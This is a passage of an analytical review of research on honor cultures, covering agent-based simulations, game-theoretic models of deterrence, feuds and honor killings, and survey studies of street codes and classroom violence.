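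Agents also can't change their strategy to suit the situation. The FulBe herders whom Moritz studied fight one kind of enemy, run from another and report a third to the police. In the simulation, these would be three different agents. If individuals could switch, a community might adjust to a better police force within a few years, without waiting for one type of person to replace another. Individuals might also stop surrendering as soon as aggression rose, which could dampen the cycle or end it.

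Finally, victims in the simulation get no help unless the police come, although people without police often rely on relatives and friends. *Cooperation Via Intimidation* (Patrzyk and Takáč, 2017) explores such help in two agent-based models. In the first, agents watch each other fight, and the resulting reputations for aggression deter attacks. In the second, agents can also intervene in each other's fights. Alliances make attacks more efficient, and common rules emerge about whom to fight. Groups willing to fight violators then maintain order. So weak authorities may lead to collective enforcement, which makes personal toughness less necessary than Nowak and colleagues' model implies.

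The original program for *The Evolutionary Basis of Honor Cultures* would make it easier for outsiders to try other rules, but a catalogue of published simulations lists its code as not found. Zia's *ABM of Honor Culture* provides a program with the same four strategies. Its agents start with between 0.4 and 0.9 units of strength. An attacker loses 0.02 units by beating a target who resists, 0.03 by losing to one, and 0.04 if the police come.

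By these numbers, if the police come with probability *q*, an attacker loses an average of 0.04*q* when his victim calls them. This is more than the 0.02 he loses by beating an honor agent once *q* is above 50 percent, and more than the 0.03 he loses in a defeat once *q* is above 75 percent. So the police start to wear attackers down faster than honor agents do somewhere between 50 and 75 percent. Honor agents became scarce at about 50 percent in the original simulation, but the match may be a coincidence, since the original losses were random and this rough comparison ignores what happens to the victims.

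Zia's program, however, differs too much from the original to replace it. Its aggressive agents choose victims without looking at reputations, so being known as a fighter doesn't prevent attacks. Its interest agents lose no strength when the police fail to come, so they can hardly die. Zia published no results from the program, but these differences show that two programs with the same four strategies can represent quite different theories.

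Nowak and colleagues also compared real countries and found that those with more honor-related language in their constitutions had lower public confidence in the police and the justice system. This fits the model, but the wording of a constitution is only an indirect sign of how people respond to insults. The influence could also run the other way, since people who think a man should settle his own disputes may be slower to trust the police.

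They nevertheless draw the strong policy conclusion that "rational and interest-based strategies will fail" in places with weak institutions unless the institutions improve. This follows from the simulation, where only the police can organize protection, but it is much less certain for societies with clans, councils or mediators. The simulation also implies that honor cultures should fade once authorities become reliable, because its long-run results don't depend on how a population started. Historical evidence is needed to tell whether real honor norms disappear this readily when police arrive.

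### Courtesy and violence

People in honor cultures repay favors as well as retaliate. *The Importance of Being Unearnest* (Hernandez, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) describes experiments in which Leung and Cohen (2011) gave participants a chance to repay a favor. Among Latino and white Southern participants, those who most approved of honor-related violence also walked farthest to do so. An archival study of American presidents and members of Congress similarly found that Southerners with military service got higher ratings for integrity. Across this work, the correlation between violence and virtue was between about 0.2 and 0.6 in people from honor cultures, and negative or absent in other people.

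This is odd if we think of kindness and vengefulness as opposites, as they are on standard personality tests. A person who scores high on agreeableness is helpful and forgiving, while one who scores low starts quarrels and holds grudges. Hernandez and colleagues offer an evolutionary explanation in a second agent-based model. Their team includes all five people who wrote the 2016 article, so the model extends the earlier research but doesn't independently check it.

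The new model separates two tendencies. One is to cooperate, which could mean trading honestly, remaining loyal to an ally or treating someone with courtesy. The other is to punish people who don't cooperate. Combining them gives four types:

- Strong Reciprocators cooperate and punish cheats. Hernandez and colleagues also call them Honorables.
- Trusters cooperate and never punish.
- Exploitive Egoists cheat, but punish anyone who fails to cooperate with them.
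- Opportunists cheat when they can get away with it and never punish. When they meet someone who might punish them, they cooperate just enough to avoid trouble.

Let *g* be the gain from cooperating, *s* the amount a cheat takes from a victim, and *p* the harm from being punished. If both sides are willing to punish, they start a feud, which multiplies the harm by *r*. An Opportunist who needs to appease someone offers a fraction *k* of full cooperation. To represent an honor culture, the model requires *g* < *s* < *p*, so that revenge hurts more than the original offense was worth. The table gives the payoff to the type on the left when it meets the type at the top. The numbers illustrate the case where *g* = 2, *s* = 3, *p* = 4, *r* = 2 and *k* = 0.5.

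| | Strong Reciprocator | Truster | Exploitive Egoist | Opportunist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Reciprocator | *g* = 2 | *g* = 2 | −*rp* = −8 | *kg* = 1 |
| Truster | *g* = 2 | *g* = 2 | −*s* = −3 | −*s* = −3 |
| Exploitive Egoist | −*rp* = −8 | *s* = 3 | −*rp* = −8 | *ks* = 1.5 |
| Opportunist | *kg* = 1 | *s* = 3 | −*ks* = −1.5 | 0 |

The full model adds a small payoff for every encounter and assumes that people sometimes miss a betrayal or imagine one.

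### Why Opportunists help Strong Reciprocators

Without Opportunists, Strong Reciprocators and Trusters do equally well with each other and with their own kind. But when they meet an Exploitive Egoist, a Truster loses 3, while a Strong Reciprocator gets into a feud and loses 8. Being willing to punish therefore only lowers a player's payoff, and Trusters displace Strong Reciprocators.

Opportunists change this because they cheat Trusters but appease Strong Reciprocators. A Strong Reciprocator ends up 4 better off than a Truster would after meeting an Opportunist, but 5 worse off after meeting an Exploitive Egoist. With these numbers, Strong Reciprocators do better than Trusters whenever Opportunists outnumber Exploitive Egoists by more than five to four. In general, the ratio of Opportunists to Exploitive Egoists must exceed (*rp* − *s*)/(*kg* + *s*). More destructive feuds raise this threshold,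 and more generous appeasement lowers it.

Opportunists need Strong Reciprocators less, but Strong Reciprocators affect how many cooperators there are to cheat. Without Strong Reciprocators, an Opportunist does better than a Truster against every remaining type, so Trusters disappear and nobody is left who cooperates willingly.

Hernandez and colleagues started each simulation with 4,800 agents, a quarter of each type, who moved around and dealt with whomever they met. An agent died if its resources fell to 0 and reproduced if they reached 15. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations of 30,000 turns each, with random payoffs that satisfied the condition above. They then repeated the simulations, leaving out one type at a time. The average percentages at the end were as follows.

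| Types present at the start | Strong Reciprocators | Trusters | Exploitive Egoists | Opportunists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 40.5 | 19.1 | 7.3 | 32.7 |
| No Opportunists | 3.5 | 78.6 | 16.8 | – |
| No Strong Reciprocators | – | 0.0 | 27.6 | 70.6 |
| No Trusters | 65.7 | – | 2.8 | 31.5 |
| No Exploitive Egoists | 42.7 | 20.1 | – | 37.2 |

Some rows add up to less than 100, mainly because the whole population occasionally died out. An independent programmer who rebuilt the model from its description got very similar results with all four types. The final percentages were almost the same whether Opportunists started at 1 percent of the population or at 25 percent.

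Honor depends on different things in the two models. In the 2016 simulation, honor agents declined when there were few aggressive agents to resist. In this one, removing the most aggressive type barely affects Strong Reciprocators, but removing the timid cheats, who exploit people unable to defend themselves, almost wipes them out. Strong Reciprocators can do well without aggressive agents because they benefit from cooperating, whereas honor agents in the 2016 simulation gain nothing from each other.

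Opportunists cheat Trusters and appease punishers, so they must be able to tell them apart. The model also assumes that they can do this without any loss of payoff. Berger and De Silva found that even a small loss from acquiring this information can undermine deterrence. An Opportunist might then prefer to treat everyone alike, which would weaken the advantage of being known as a punisher.

The starting mix of strategies matters more here than in the 2016 model. When Hernandez and colleagues started with random proportions, Strong Reciprocators ended up behind Opportunists if they began as less than about 12 percent of the population, and clearly overtook them only if they began as 17 percent or more. In this model, whether a lawless frontier develops an honor culture might therefore depend on who settles it. This fits the historical argument that settlers from the violent borderlands between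 England and Scotland brought honor norms to the American South, where weak institutions allowed the norms to flourish.

Strong Reciprocators were the most common type when cheating brought moderately or considerably larger gains than cooperating, as it usually does among herders. In the tenth of cases where the temptation to cheat was greatest, they were no longer the most common, because very large gains from cheating also meant very damaging feuds.

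### Does this explain the correlation?

At the start of each simulation, agents' tendencies to cooperate and to punish were uncorrelated. By the end, the correlation was 0.49, within the range Leung and Cohen found among people from honor cultures. Most of the survivors were either Strong Reciprocators, who do both, or Opportunists, who are inclined to do neither. In simulations without Opportunists, the correlation was −0.89, because nearly everyone was either a Truster, who tends to cooperate but not punish, or an Egoist, who tends to punish but not cooperate.

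The match is weaker than it looks because Leung and Cohen compared individuals from the same cultural background. The 0.49 can be calculated from the average percentages in the first row of the table, so it describes all 1,000 simulated societies combined. Those percentages varied widely between societies, with standard deviations of 37 percentage points for Strong Reciprocators and 35 for Opportunists, and many runs lost one or more types altogether. If some societies ended up mostly with Strong Reciprocators and others mostly with Opportunists, the combined figure would be high even if there were little variation within any one society.

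The correlation between virtue and violence also appears only when punishments are severe. When Hernandez and colleagues allowed punishments mild enough that being cheated was worse than a feud, the correlation fell to about zero. Strong Reciprocators, who return favors and punish cheats, did best with mild punishments, growing to 64.5 percent of the population while Opportunists shrank to 2.8 percent.

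Harsher punishment also discourages willing cooperation. In 3,000 simulations without the honor-culture condition, it led to fewer Strong Reciprocators and more Opportunists because feuds became more destructive. Some of the courtesy in such a society comes from fear, so an Opportunist who is polite to a dangerous man may look just like a Strong Reciprocator until he meets someone he can safely cheat.

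Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge a simpler explanation. People in an honor culture may learn a single ideal of manhood that includes both toughness and generosity. If only some of them accept the ideal, the two traits will tend to be correlated even without natural selection. The two accounts are compatible, since the model could explain why such an ideal survives, but the correlation alone isn't enough to determine which is right.

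### What people chose

To test whether real people would respond to these incentives, Hernandez and colleagues recruited 418 American adults online to play 50 rounds of a game, choosing one of the four strategies each round. The strategies were numbered rather than named, and participants could see all the payoffs. They thought they were playing with 33 other people, but the others were computer programs. Each point was worth 50 cents, and participants earned an average of $3.28 on top of a $2 fee.

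In some games, no one could choose the Opportunist strategy. The table gives the percentage of rounds in which participants chose each strategy, with the simulation's predictions in parentheses.

| Game | Strong Reciprocator | Truster | Exploitive Egoist | Opportunist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With Opportunists | 26 (41) | 15 (19) | 8 (7) | 51 (33) |
| Without Opportunists | 15 (3.5) | 61 (79) | 24 (17) | – |

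Removing the Opportunists made the Strong Reciprocator strategy less popular, as the model predicted, but the effect was much smaller than in the simulation. The drop is more impressive because half of all choices had gone to the Opportunist strategy, so one might have expected every other strategy to gain when it was removed. Harsher punishments also had the expected effect. Between the mildest and the harshest version, Strong Reciprocator choices fell from 30 to 18 percent and Opportunist choices rose from 48 to 58 percent.

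Participants were more cautious than the simulated agents. They chose the strategy that limits the worst possible loss half the time, which Hernandez and colleagues attribute to risk aversion. Some also kept cooperating and punishing after this had become a poor strategy, perhaps because they cared about fairness or getting even.

The experiment supports the claim that these payoffs make the strategies more or less attractive, but it is weaker evidence about how a culture forms. The computer programs didn't react to participants, so a change in one person's behavior couldn't spread to others. Szekely and Gambetta noted the same limitation in Benard's research. Participants also had to choose ready-made combinations of cooperation and punishment, so the experiment couldn't test whether naturally generous people are also vengeful.

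*Honour, Competition and Cooperation across 13 Societies* (Jin, Romano and colleagues, 2025) provides a better test of that question. The researchers measured honor values in 3,371 people and had them play two games for money with others from their own society. In one, players spent money trying to take their partner's. In the other, both players benefited if their combined contributions to a joint project reached a target. In societies where people saw honor values as more common, participants competed harder but also contributed more. These relationships were modest, and when the researchers reanalyzed earlier studies of games in which players always earn most by acting selfishly, honor values didn't predict cooperation.

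Jin and colleagues' results for individuals are closer to Leung and Cohen's pattern. In societies with weak honor norms, people who personally valued self-promotion and retaliation contributed less to the joint project. This relationship was weaker in societies with stronger honor norms, and in some it may have reversed. People who value revenge therefore seem to be less cooperative in some places but not in others. However, Jin and colleagues measured retaliation and self-promotion together, so some of the difference may come from how each society regards boasting.

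## Does a reputation for toughness prevent violence or move it to others?

A robber who avoids a tough man may go home, or he may rob the man's neighbor. The deterrence game has no neighbor, so any theft the defender deters is prevented. In Nowak and colleagues' simulation, honor agents also helped others by wearing down aggressive agents. But if toughness only sends the robber next door, the community is no safer, and the neighbor has a reason to become tough too.

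### The code of the streets

Two models of this problem draw on the sociologist Elijah Anderson's fieldwork in Philadelphia. Anderson (1994), in *The code of the streets*, describes the informal rules that govern public behavior in poor black neighborhoods. People must show by their clothes, walk and expression that they are capable of violence, and they must take revenge if attacked or expect more attacks. Anderson calls the code "a cultural adaptation to a profound lack of faith in the police". He writes that residents see the police as serving white society, and that officers may not come when called.

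Residents distinguish "decent" families, who hold mainstream values, from "street" families, who believe in the code. Most families try to be decent, but many people behave both ways at different times. A boy from a decent family may act tough on the street and be polite to his teachers an hour later. Decent parents dislike the code but often make sure their children know it, because a child who looks weak is in danger outdoors.

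The code also gives people reasons to attack. A boy can gain respect by taking someone's jacket or throwing the first punch, and Anderson reports that there are always people looking for a fight to improve their standing. So a tough reputation protects against robbers, but other young men also want one for themselves.

### Thieves with little to lose

De Courson, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2023), in *Why is violence high and persistent in deprived communities?*, concentrate on protection. Their model has 100,000 agents, whose resources fluctuate at random. Each agent tries to stay above a "desperation threshold", the level it needs to meet its basic needs, which the model sets at zero. It wants to end up with as many resources as possible, but loses a fraction of its final score for every period below the threshold and for every fight it loses. In each period it chooses one of three strategies:

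- Exploitation means trying to take 10 units of resources from someone else. The police catch the thief one time in three, which costs him 20 units.
- Violence means fighting back against thieves. A coin toss decides who gets the 10 units, and the loser suffers an injury. Violent agents also occasionally attack someone by mistake, which leads to a fight if the other agent is violent too.
- Submission means never fighting.

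With these numbers, stealing from a submissive victim breaks even on average, because the thief has a two-in-three chance of gaining 10 and a one-in-three chance of losing 20. If the victim fights, the thief loses 3.3 on average, before counting injuries. An agent with enough to live on therefore has no reason to steal.

The same gamble makes more sense for a desperate agent. Suppose he has −5 units. If he does nothing, he will probably still be close to −5 in the next period, because resources change slowly. If he steals from a submissive victim, he has a two-thirds chance of reaching +5 and a one-third chance of falling to −25. Since he is already below the threshold, the fall makes little difference to him. Even against a victim who fights, he has a one-third chance of rising above the threshold. In the simulations, desperate agents stole almost regardless of how many other agents were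 violent.

A challenger in the deterrence game can walk away from a tough defender and be no worse off. But a desperate thief who walks away is still desperate, so he looks for someone else to rob.

### Where the theft goes

Each thief in the model looks at *n* randomly chosen agents, can tell without effort which are violent, and robs a submissive one if there is one. Violence gives an agent more protection as *n* increases. If *n* is 1, toughness makes no difference to whom the thief robs.

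*The desperation threshold* (Du Buisson de Courson, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the same model, gives formulas for an agent's risk of being a thief's target. Let *p* be the share of agents who steal, *v* the share who are violent, and *n* the number of potential targets each thief chooses among. In each period, the risk is about *pv*<sup>*n*−1</sup> for a violent agent and about *p*(1 − *v*<sup>*n*</sup>)/(1 − *v*) for a submissive one. The table shows these risks when 2 percent of agents steal and each thief chooses among ten targets.

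| Share of agents who are violent | Risk to a violent agent | Risk to a submissive agent | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| 50% | 0.004% | 4% | 2% |
| 90% | 0.8% | 13% | 2% |
| 99% | 1.8% | 19% | 2% |

Violence protects violent agents by shifting thefts to submissive ones. The average risk of being targeted stays the same because every thief still picks somebody, so De Courson and colleagues describe violence as a "deflector" rather than a deterrent. Violence reduces successful thefts only once thieves can no longer find submissive victims, because they then have to fight, and they lose half the time.

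The table also helps explain why violence becomes less attractive and then more attractive as it spreads. When almost nobody is violent, a violent agent is protected without getting hurt, because thieves choose someone else and it has almost no other violent agents to fight. As violence spreads, violent agents start to attack each other by mistake and get hurt. Submission is still fairly safe, since the risk has risen only from 2 to 4 percent by the time half the population is violent. But when nearly everyone is violent, almost all the thieves target the few submissive agents, and protection becomes worth the injuries.

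De Courson and colleagues compare this to locking a bicycle. If you leave your bicycle among dozens of unlocked ones, you may not need a lock, because a thief has many others to choose from. If all the others have locks, he will probably take yours.

### Why equally poor neighborhoods can differ

The outcome depends mainly on the desperation rate, the share of agents below the threshold. When de Courson and colleagues started with no violent agents, violence rose with the desperation rate, and once the rate reached about 3 percent, every agent who wasn't stealing was violent. When they started with everyone violent, the population often stayed violent at much lower desperation rates.

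If a neighborhood becomes poor enough for everyone to turn violent, a partial recovery may not make it peaceful again, because anyone who stops looking tough becomes the easiest target. Two equally poor neighborhoods could therefore have very different levels of violence if one used to be poorer. This dependence on past conditions is called hysteresis.

Hysteresis occurs only when thieves can choose among enough agents and desperation lasts. Du Buisson de Courson found none when thieves chose among just five agents, because submissive agents then stood out less. In the main simulations, the correlation between an agent's resources in one period and the next was 0.99, so it was still about 0.6 after fifty periods. With a correlation of 0.9 between consecutive periods, almost none remains after fifty, and hysteresis disappeared even when thieves could choose among 500 agents.

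An agent who expects his finances to recover soon can wait. If most potential victims are violent, he often prefers not to steal, so toughness prevents theft in this case. Whether toughness prevents harm or moves it to others therefore depends partly on how badly the thief needs the money.

The violent state may also be less stable than it looks. A lone submissive agent does very badly, but if a modest number became submissive together, they would share the risk, and the population could then return to low violence. Unlike Berger and De Silva's agents, agents in this model never try a strategy by mistake. If they did, enough of them might become submissive by chance to end the violence. Johnstone and Bshary, who developed an earlier model, thought that populations were unlikely to remain violent because their members do worse on average. De Courson and colleagues reply that a human community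 could still be trapped for a few generations, which is plausible.

Two other simplifications affect what the results mean. Agents gain a tough reputation by choosing to be violent, even if they have never fought, and most never do. High "violence" in the model therefore means that many people are ready to fight, not that assaults are common. The population simulations also ignore how theft changes the number of poor people. Desperate thieves lose resources on average, so in a more realistic model they might become poorer and keep stealing, which could make the violence harder to escape.

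### Fighting to be mistaken for someone dangerous

*Street Crime and Street Culture* (Silverman 2002) uses Anderson's terms to explain why people go looking for fights, which protection from thieves doesn't explain. The model has three types of people, and nobody can see another person's type. "Street" people gain from attacking a passive victim but lose from attacking someone who fights back. "Decent" people lose from any violence they commit, and "weak" people are incapable of violence.

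People meet in random pairs, and each decides whether to be violent. Other people may hear about the encounter only if both are violent. A decent person who fights is worse off that day, but people who hear about the fight may take him for a street person and leave him alone in future.

Silverman considers people who live for two periods, youth and old age. In what he calls a street culture, all young people except the weak are violent toward everyone. Old decent people never fight, since they have no future left to protect, but those who built a reputation in youth still benefit from it. Old street people without one defer to them. This would explain why violence tends to decline with age.

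In Silverman's numerical example, a quarter of people are street, a quarter are decent and half are weak. A decent person loses 1 unit by committing violence and 100 by being the target of it. The share of young people who are violent is 24 percent if they don't care about their reputations and 50 percent if they do, although in the second case only half of the violent people have any direct interest in violence.

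The example shows how large the effect could be, but Silverman's conditions for a street culture would fail if an old street person's gain from attacking a passive victim were slightly larger or smaller relative to his loss from a fight. With the proportions used here, he is exactly indifferent between attacking someone with a reputation and deferring to him.

Decent people in this model have a reason to choose dangerous opponents who will fight back, because nobody hears about a one-sided attack and so it doesn't improve the attacker's reputation. Silverman interprets this as a kind of honor, since it makes attacking a weak person seem pointless. A reputation for toughness can therefore deter a thief but attract a young man who wants to prove himself.

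### Policing and poverty

In both models, poverty encourages violence, but for different reasons. Silverman argues that losing $50 worth of groceries matters more to a poor person, who therefore has more to gain from being left alone. A criminal record may also do less damage to someone with poor job prospects. In de Courson and colleagues' model, poverty creates desperate people, and everyone else becomes violent to avoid being their victim. Attitudes to violence among everyone else should therefore depend more on the neighborhood's poverty than on their own income, whereas property crime should depend more on individual poverty. Anderson's decent parents, who are often better off than their neighbors but still teach their children the code, fit this prediction.

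Helping the poorest could therefore make even people who receive no help safer. But because of hysteresis, a violent neighborhood might not improve until the help was large enough, and then change suddenly. De Courson and colleagues warn that someone studying a small program could wrongly conclude that economic support doesn't reduce violence. The warning is fair, but it also makes the theory hard to refute, since its supporters can always say that a failed program was too small.

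In De Courson and colleagues' model, inequality matters only because it leaves more people below a fixed threshold, so making the rich richer wouldn't increase violence. This fits poorly with Wilson and Daly's study of Chicago, in which median household income didn't predict homicide rates once they controlled for inequality. De Courson and colleagues point out that people may need more to feel secure when their neighbors have more. If the threshold rose in proportion to median resources, only inequality would matter.

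Harsher punishment of thieves had no clear effect on violence in the simulations. If the fine in the earlier example were 40 units, the desperate thief would risk falling to −45 instead of −25, but his chance of escaping desperation would be the same. A higher chance of being caught reduces his chance of success, and Du Buisson de Courson found that it lowered violence slightly. Making fights more damaging to the losers reduced violence much more, because most violent agents aren't desperate and can respond to the threat of greater damage.

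Anderson gives another reason prison may not deter the most committed young men. They have few legitimate opportunities to lose, and a prison term can improve their reputation. But in Silverman's model, weak law enforcement makes a street culture more likely, because fighting has milder consequences and victims are less likely to get their property back.

Cutting the gains from street crime can backfire. If street people gain a great deal from attacks, they won't defer to anyone, so a tough reputation is worthless. If policing reduces their gains only somewhat, they may start to avoid people with tough reputations, which gives decent people a reason to acquire one.

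Silverman suggests that the police could instead concentrate on unseen offenses, such as petty theft and vandalism. A decent person only pretending to be dangerous has no reason to commit a crime that nobody will see, so these arrests would mainly remove real street people. A tough reputation would then be less useful, and decent people might stop fighting. This would work only if the police caught the right people and residents did not become even less willing to call the police.

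He also predicts that street cultures are more likely in well-connected communities. When news travels easily, a fight is more likely to earn someone a tough reputation, but more people have one, so each is worth less. The first effect is stronger in his model. The prediction agrees with the break-even condition but contradicts the common view that close social ties make neighborhoods safer.

The models differ most on what happens when conditions improve. In De Courson and colleagues' model, a violent state can persist where a peaceful one is also possible. Silverman shows that where a street culture can exist, decent people will commit some violence in every equilibrium, given certain assumptions about beliefs and strategies. But once the conditions for a street culture disappear, nothing in his model sustains it.

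### Are people who follow the code safer?

If toughness diverts violence, people who follow the code should be victims less often than their neighbors. Stewart, Schreck and Simons (2006) tested this in *I Ain't Gonna Let No One Disrespect Me* by interviewing 720 African American adolescents from 259 neighborhoods in Iowa and Georgia. The first interviews were in 1997, when the adolescents were 10 to 13 years old, and the second were two years later.

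Adolescents who initially agreed more strongly with the code were more likely to be victims of violence later. Each one-unit increase in agreement was associated with a 16 percent higher risk, even after the researchers controlled for earlier victimization, violent friends, the adolescents' own violence and neighborhood conditions. The code seemed most harmful in violent neighborhoods, where Anderson's account implies it should be most useful. Among adolescents who rejected it, living in a violent neighborhood made hardly any difference to their risk.

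Stewart and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, neither of which they could test. Young men who want respect may seek out tough opponents, as in Silverman's model, or some adolescents may try to look tough without convincing anyone. The researchers also cite a small study of homeless young people in which those who acted tougher were victims less often, so the effect may depend on who is being tough and where.

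*The code of the street and violent versus property crime victimization* reports that people who believed in the code had a higher risk of break-ins as well as assault. Theft might differ from assault because a thief wants money rather than respect, but this finding gives no support to the idea that a tough reputation diverts property crime in general. It is weak evidence about robbery, since a burglar who waits until nobody is home has little reason to care how well the owner fights.

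### Honor in German classrooms

Schools have authorities, but teachers can't watch every corridor. In *Honor in the Wild*, Windzio and Baier (2023) analyzed surveys from 2013, 2015 and 2017 covering 26,284 pupils, most of them about 15, in 1,365 classes in the German state of Lower Saxony. Pupils rated five statements on a scale from 1 to 4, including that a man who won't defend himself against insults with violence is a weakling, and that a real man will strike someone who speaks ill of his family. A pupil's average rating measured individual honor, and the class average measured class-wide honor.

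Pupils counted as violent if they had deliberately hit or kicked another pupil or extorted money or possessions at least once in the previous six months. About 16 percent met this definition.

Windzio and Baier took their main prediction from a 1973 model by John Maynard Smith and George Price. In that model, a player using the Prober-Retaliator strategy sometimes attacks to see how an opponent responds, then continues if the opponent gives in and stops if he fights back. Windzio and Baier expected honor-minded pupils to be more violent than others, but by a smaller margin in classes where many pupils retaliate, because probing is riskier there.

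The results matched this prediction. Individual and class-wide honor were both associated with more violence, even after controls for school type, grades, violence by parents and a taste for risk. The probability of violence was higher for a pupil one standard deviation above the mean in honor than for one equally far below it, by 7.9 percentage points in classes with low average honor and by 5.8 points in classes with high average honor.

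The gap could have narrowed because retaliation deterred the tougher pupils or because the others became more violent. Combining the published odds ratios suggests that the second explanation is closer to what happened. For a pupil one standard deviation above the mean, moving to a class with average honor one point higher goes with an increase of only about 2 percent in the odds of violence, compared with about 80 percent for a pupil one standard deviation below the mean. (Odds are the probability of being violent divided by the probability of not being violent.) The much higher violence of the more peaceful pupils when they have tough classmates resembles de Courson and colleagues' neighborhoods, where people become violent because those around them are.

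Windzio and Baier also calculated what would happen if individual and class-wide honor rose together. The interaction between the two reduces violence, so deterrence should eventually cancel out the harm. But the predicted share of violent pupils rose from 16 to 27 percent at the highest class average in their data, 1.02 points above the overall mean. It returned to 16 percent only at 2.73 points above the mean, far above any class in their data. They therefore concluded that schools shouldn't hope that mutual deterrence will reduce violence.

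They had also expected more violence in classes that mixed honor-minded and peaceful pupils, where aggressive pupils would find more easy victims, but they found no significant effect. This doesn't rule out diversion, which could change who gets hurt without changing the total. The study analyzed who committed violence, not who suffered it, so it can't show whether tough pupils diverted violence to weaker classmates.

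The narrower gap does not appear everywhere. Stewart and Simons (2010), in *Race, Code of the Street, and Violent Delinquency*, studied more than 700 African American adolescents and found that personal belief in the code had a stronger effect on violence in neighborhoods where the code was widespread. Classrooms, where teachers are nearby, may work differently from streets that residents think the police have abandoned. The German result was also somewhat fragile, because the difference between high- and low-honor classes was no longer statistically significant when Windzio and Baier analyzed boys separately with the full set of controls.

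Causation is hard to establish from any of these surveys. Each German pupil answered only once, so a boy who had already hit someone might have adopted honor values afterward to justify it. Violent pupils may also end up in the same schools, and the sample didn't allow Windzio and Baier to compare classes within a school. Stewart and colleagues interviewed their participants twice, which gives better evidence about timing. Belief in the code predicted later victimization, but earlier victimization didn't predict later belief. Something they didn't measure could still have caused both the belief and the victimization.

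The surveys also measure young people's attitudes toward violence, not the reputations on which the models depend. A boy can agree with every survey statement endorsing violence without anyone being afraid of him. Fader and León (2024), in *Code of the Street 25 Years Later*, find substantial support for Anderson's main arguments but criticize researchers for reducing his theory to attitude scales.

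## Why do feuds persist, and how do groups limit them?

In the models so far, each person builds a reputation alone. In many honor cultures, a man also shares one with his relatives. If someone kills his brother, the whole family loses standing until one of them takes revenge, sometimes on an uninvolved relative of the killer. In a feud, two families or groups take turns committing such acts. *Two of a Kind* (Handfield and Thrasher, 2019) notes that feuds can cause dozens of deaths over several decades. It is hard to explain such long feuds as successful deterrence, because a threat that a family has to carry out repeatedly isn't deterring its enemies very well.

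### Why the two sides take turns

Thrasher and Handfield borrow a model from the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson, who published it in 1982 to explain the price wars in Selten's chain-store paradox. Most firms in the model are weak, but a few would rather fight than give way, and competitors can't tell which kind a firm is until it yields.

A weak family that expects many more challenges should therefore fight, just as a tough one would. The two behave differently only when few challenges remain.

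Nearly everyone in an honor society retaliates. The few families that can't keep up the violence leave after their neighbors shame and ostracize them. The remaining families all look tough, although most may be weak. Thrasher and Handfield cite the sociologist Diego Gambetta, who describes how prisoners try to find out who is weak as early as possible by testing newcomers with minor assaults to see who fights back.

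Revenge alternates because only the family whose honor is in doubt has a reason to attack. If a man from family A kills a man from family B, B's honor is in doubt and A's is not. When B kills someone from A, the positions reverse. If the families were fighting over land, both would have a reason to attack at any time, and Thrasher and Handfield would expect the violence either to grow into a war or to die out. In a feud, a family that has just taken revenge has nothing more to prove, so the killing can continue for decades without escalating.

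This account of the turns is plausible, but it assumes that the neighbors treat B's revenge as a new injury to A, even though A killed first. Thrasher and Handfield add this assumption to Kreps and Wilson's model, in which a competitor has no reputation to repair after a price war. If the neighbors thought B's revenge had settled the matter, the feud would end there. A family in the model can also only fight or yield, so the model can't explain why B would kill one man in return rather than three.

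*First My Brother, Then a Blood-Taker, Then My Brother Forever* (Ergaver, 2017), a study of Montenegrin and Albanian customs, suggests that when a deliberate injury upset the balance of power between clans, the injured clan tried to restore it by returning the injury. Killing three men for one would have upset the balance again.

Feuds may also be rarer than their fame suggests. *Culture Clash* (Fouka and Schläpfer, 2022) cites a study of Corsica, an island known for its vendettas, that found killings over honor were very infrequent. If fear of a feud keeps most quarrels from turning violent, the feuds that do occur are cases where this deterrence failed.

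### Why relatives insist on revenge

Revenge protects the whole family, but one person usually has to carry it out. Suppose an act of revenge gives ten relatives, including the avenger, 1 unit of safety each, but the risk to the avenger amounts to a loss of 6. The family gains 4 overall, but the avenger loses 5. Each relative would therefore rather leave the revenge to another.

Thrasher and Handfield suggest that honor norms solve this problem. A man is willing to defend his family's honor if he expects enough of his relatives to do the same, and he faces disgrace if he refuses. In the example, he acts if disgrace would be worse for him than a loss of 5. They cite anthropologist Christopher Boehm's research on Montenegro as evidence that families put heavy pressure on their members, and note that some avengers act reluctantly, because they expect to be ashamed if they don't. These men differ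 from Robert Frank's hot-tempered avenger, who can't restrain himself.

The norm and the incentive to look tough then reinforce each other. If outsiders know that a family shames members who won't fight, they will expect revenge and be more careful about provoking that family. This gives the family more reason to enforce the norm. Among the Pathan tribes of Afghanistan, everyone had a duty to ostracize people who broke the honor code. Even a man who ostracized them only to protect his own honor was enforcing the code for the tribe.

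Thrasher and Handfield present this feedback as a conjecture. It would help explain why people in honor cultures can seem rigidly committed to revenge, and why a family struggles to leave a feud even when most of its members are tired of it. Handfield and Thrasher also observe that people in honor cultures regain lost honor through defiance, not through apology or reparation, even though an apology is the easiest way to end most quarrels.

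### Violence against a group's own members

Honor killings need a different explanation from revenge, because there is no outsider to deter. Thrasher and Handfield think that part of the purpose is to frighten the victim's relatives into obedience, but they point out that the killers usually want the neighbors to know, which wouldn't be necessary if the family were the only audience.

One argument is that the killing is also a signal to families who might marry into the family. Suppose a scandal about one daughter has put her sister's marriage in doubt. The groom's family can't observe how the sister behaves, and will reject her unless it gets reassurance. The marriage is worth 1 to the sister's family if she has nothing to hide, but only 0.6 if she does, because it may fail when the truth comes out.

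If the family loses 0.8 by punishing the first daughter, the punishment is worthwhile only when her sister has nothing to hide. The family then gains 0.2 overall, while a family with more secrets would lose 0.2 overall. The groom's family can therefore take the punishment as good evidence about the bride. If the family lost less than 0.6 by punishing her, the punishment would be worthwhile for both kinds of family, so the groom's family would learn nothing from it. Thrasher and Handfield use this to explain why the violence is so extreme.

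The theory explains why honor killings are public, and it fits a claim by the anthropologist Gideon Kressel that they are more common in socially mobile middle-class families than in families whose position is secure. But Thrasher and Handfield acknowledge that any large enough sacrifice could serve as the signal. They suggest that families choose killing because it also deters other relatives and permanently removes the person whose conduct threatens the family's reputation.

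Some killings are hard to explain as signals. Handfield and Thrasher mention families who kill victims of rape, although a rape is no evidence of how the victim's sisters behave. They also discuss a father in Arizona who killed his daughter for being "too westernized". The killing could bring him a long prison sentence but no admiration from his neighbors. They conclude that some people follow honor norms whatever the consequences.

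The signaling account explains revenge better than it explains honor killings. Others want to know how a man responds to an attack, and he shows them directly when he retaliates, but a family that kills a daughter provides at best indirect evidence about her sisters.

### Letting each group punish its own

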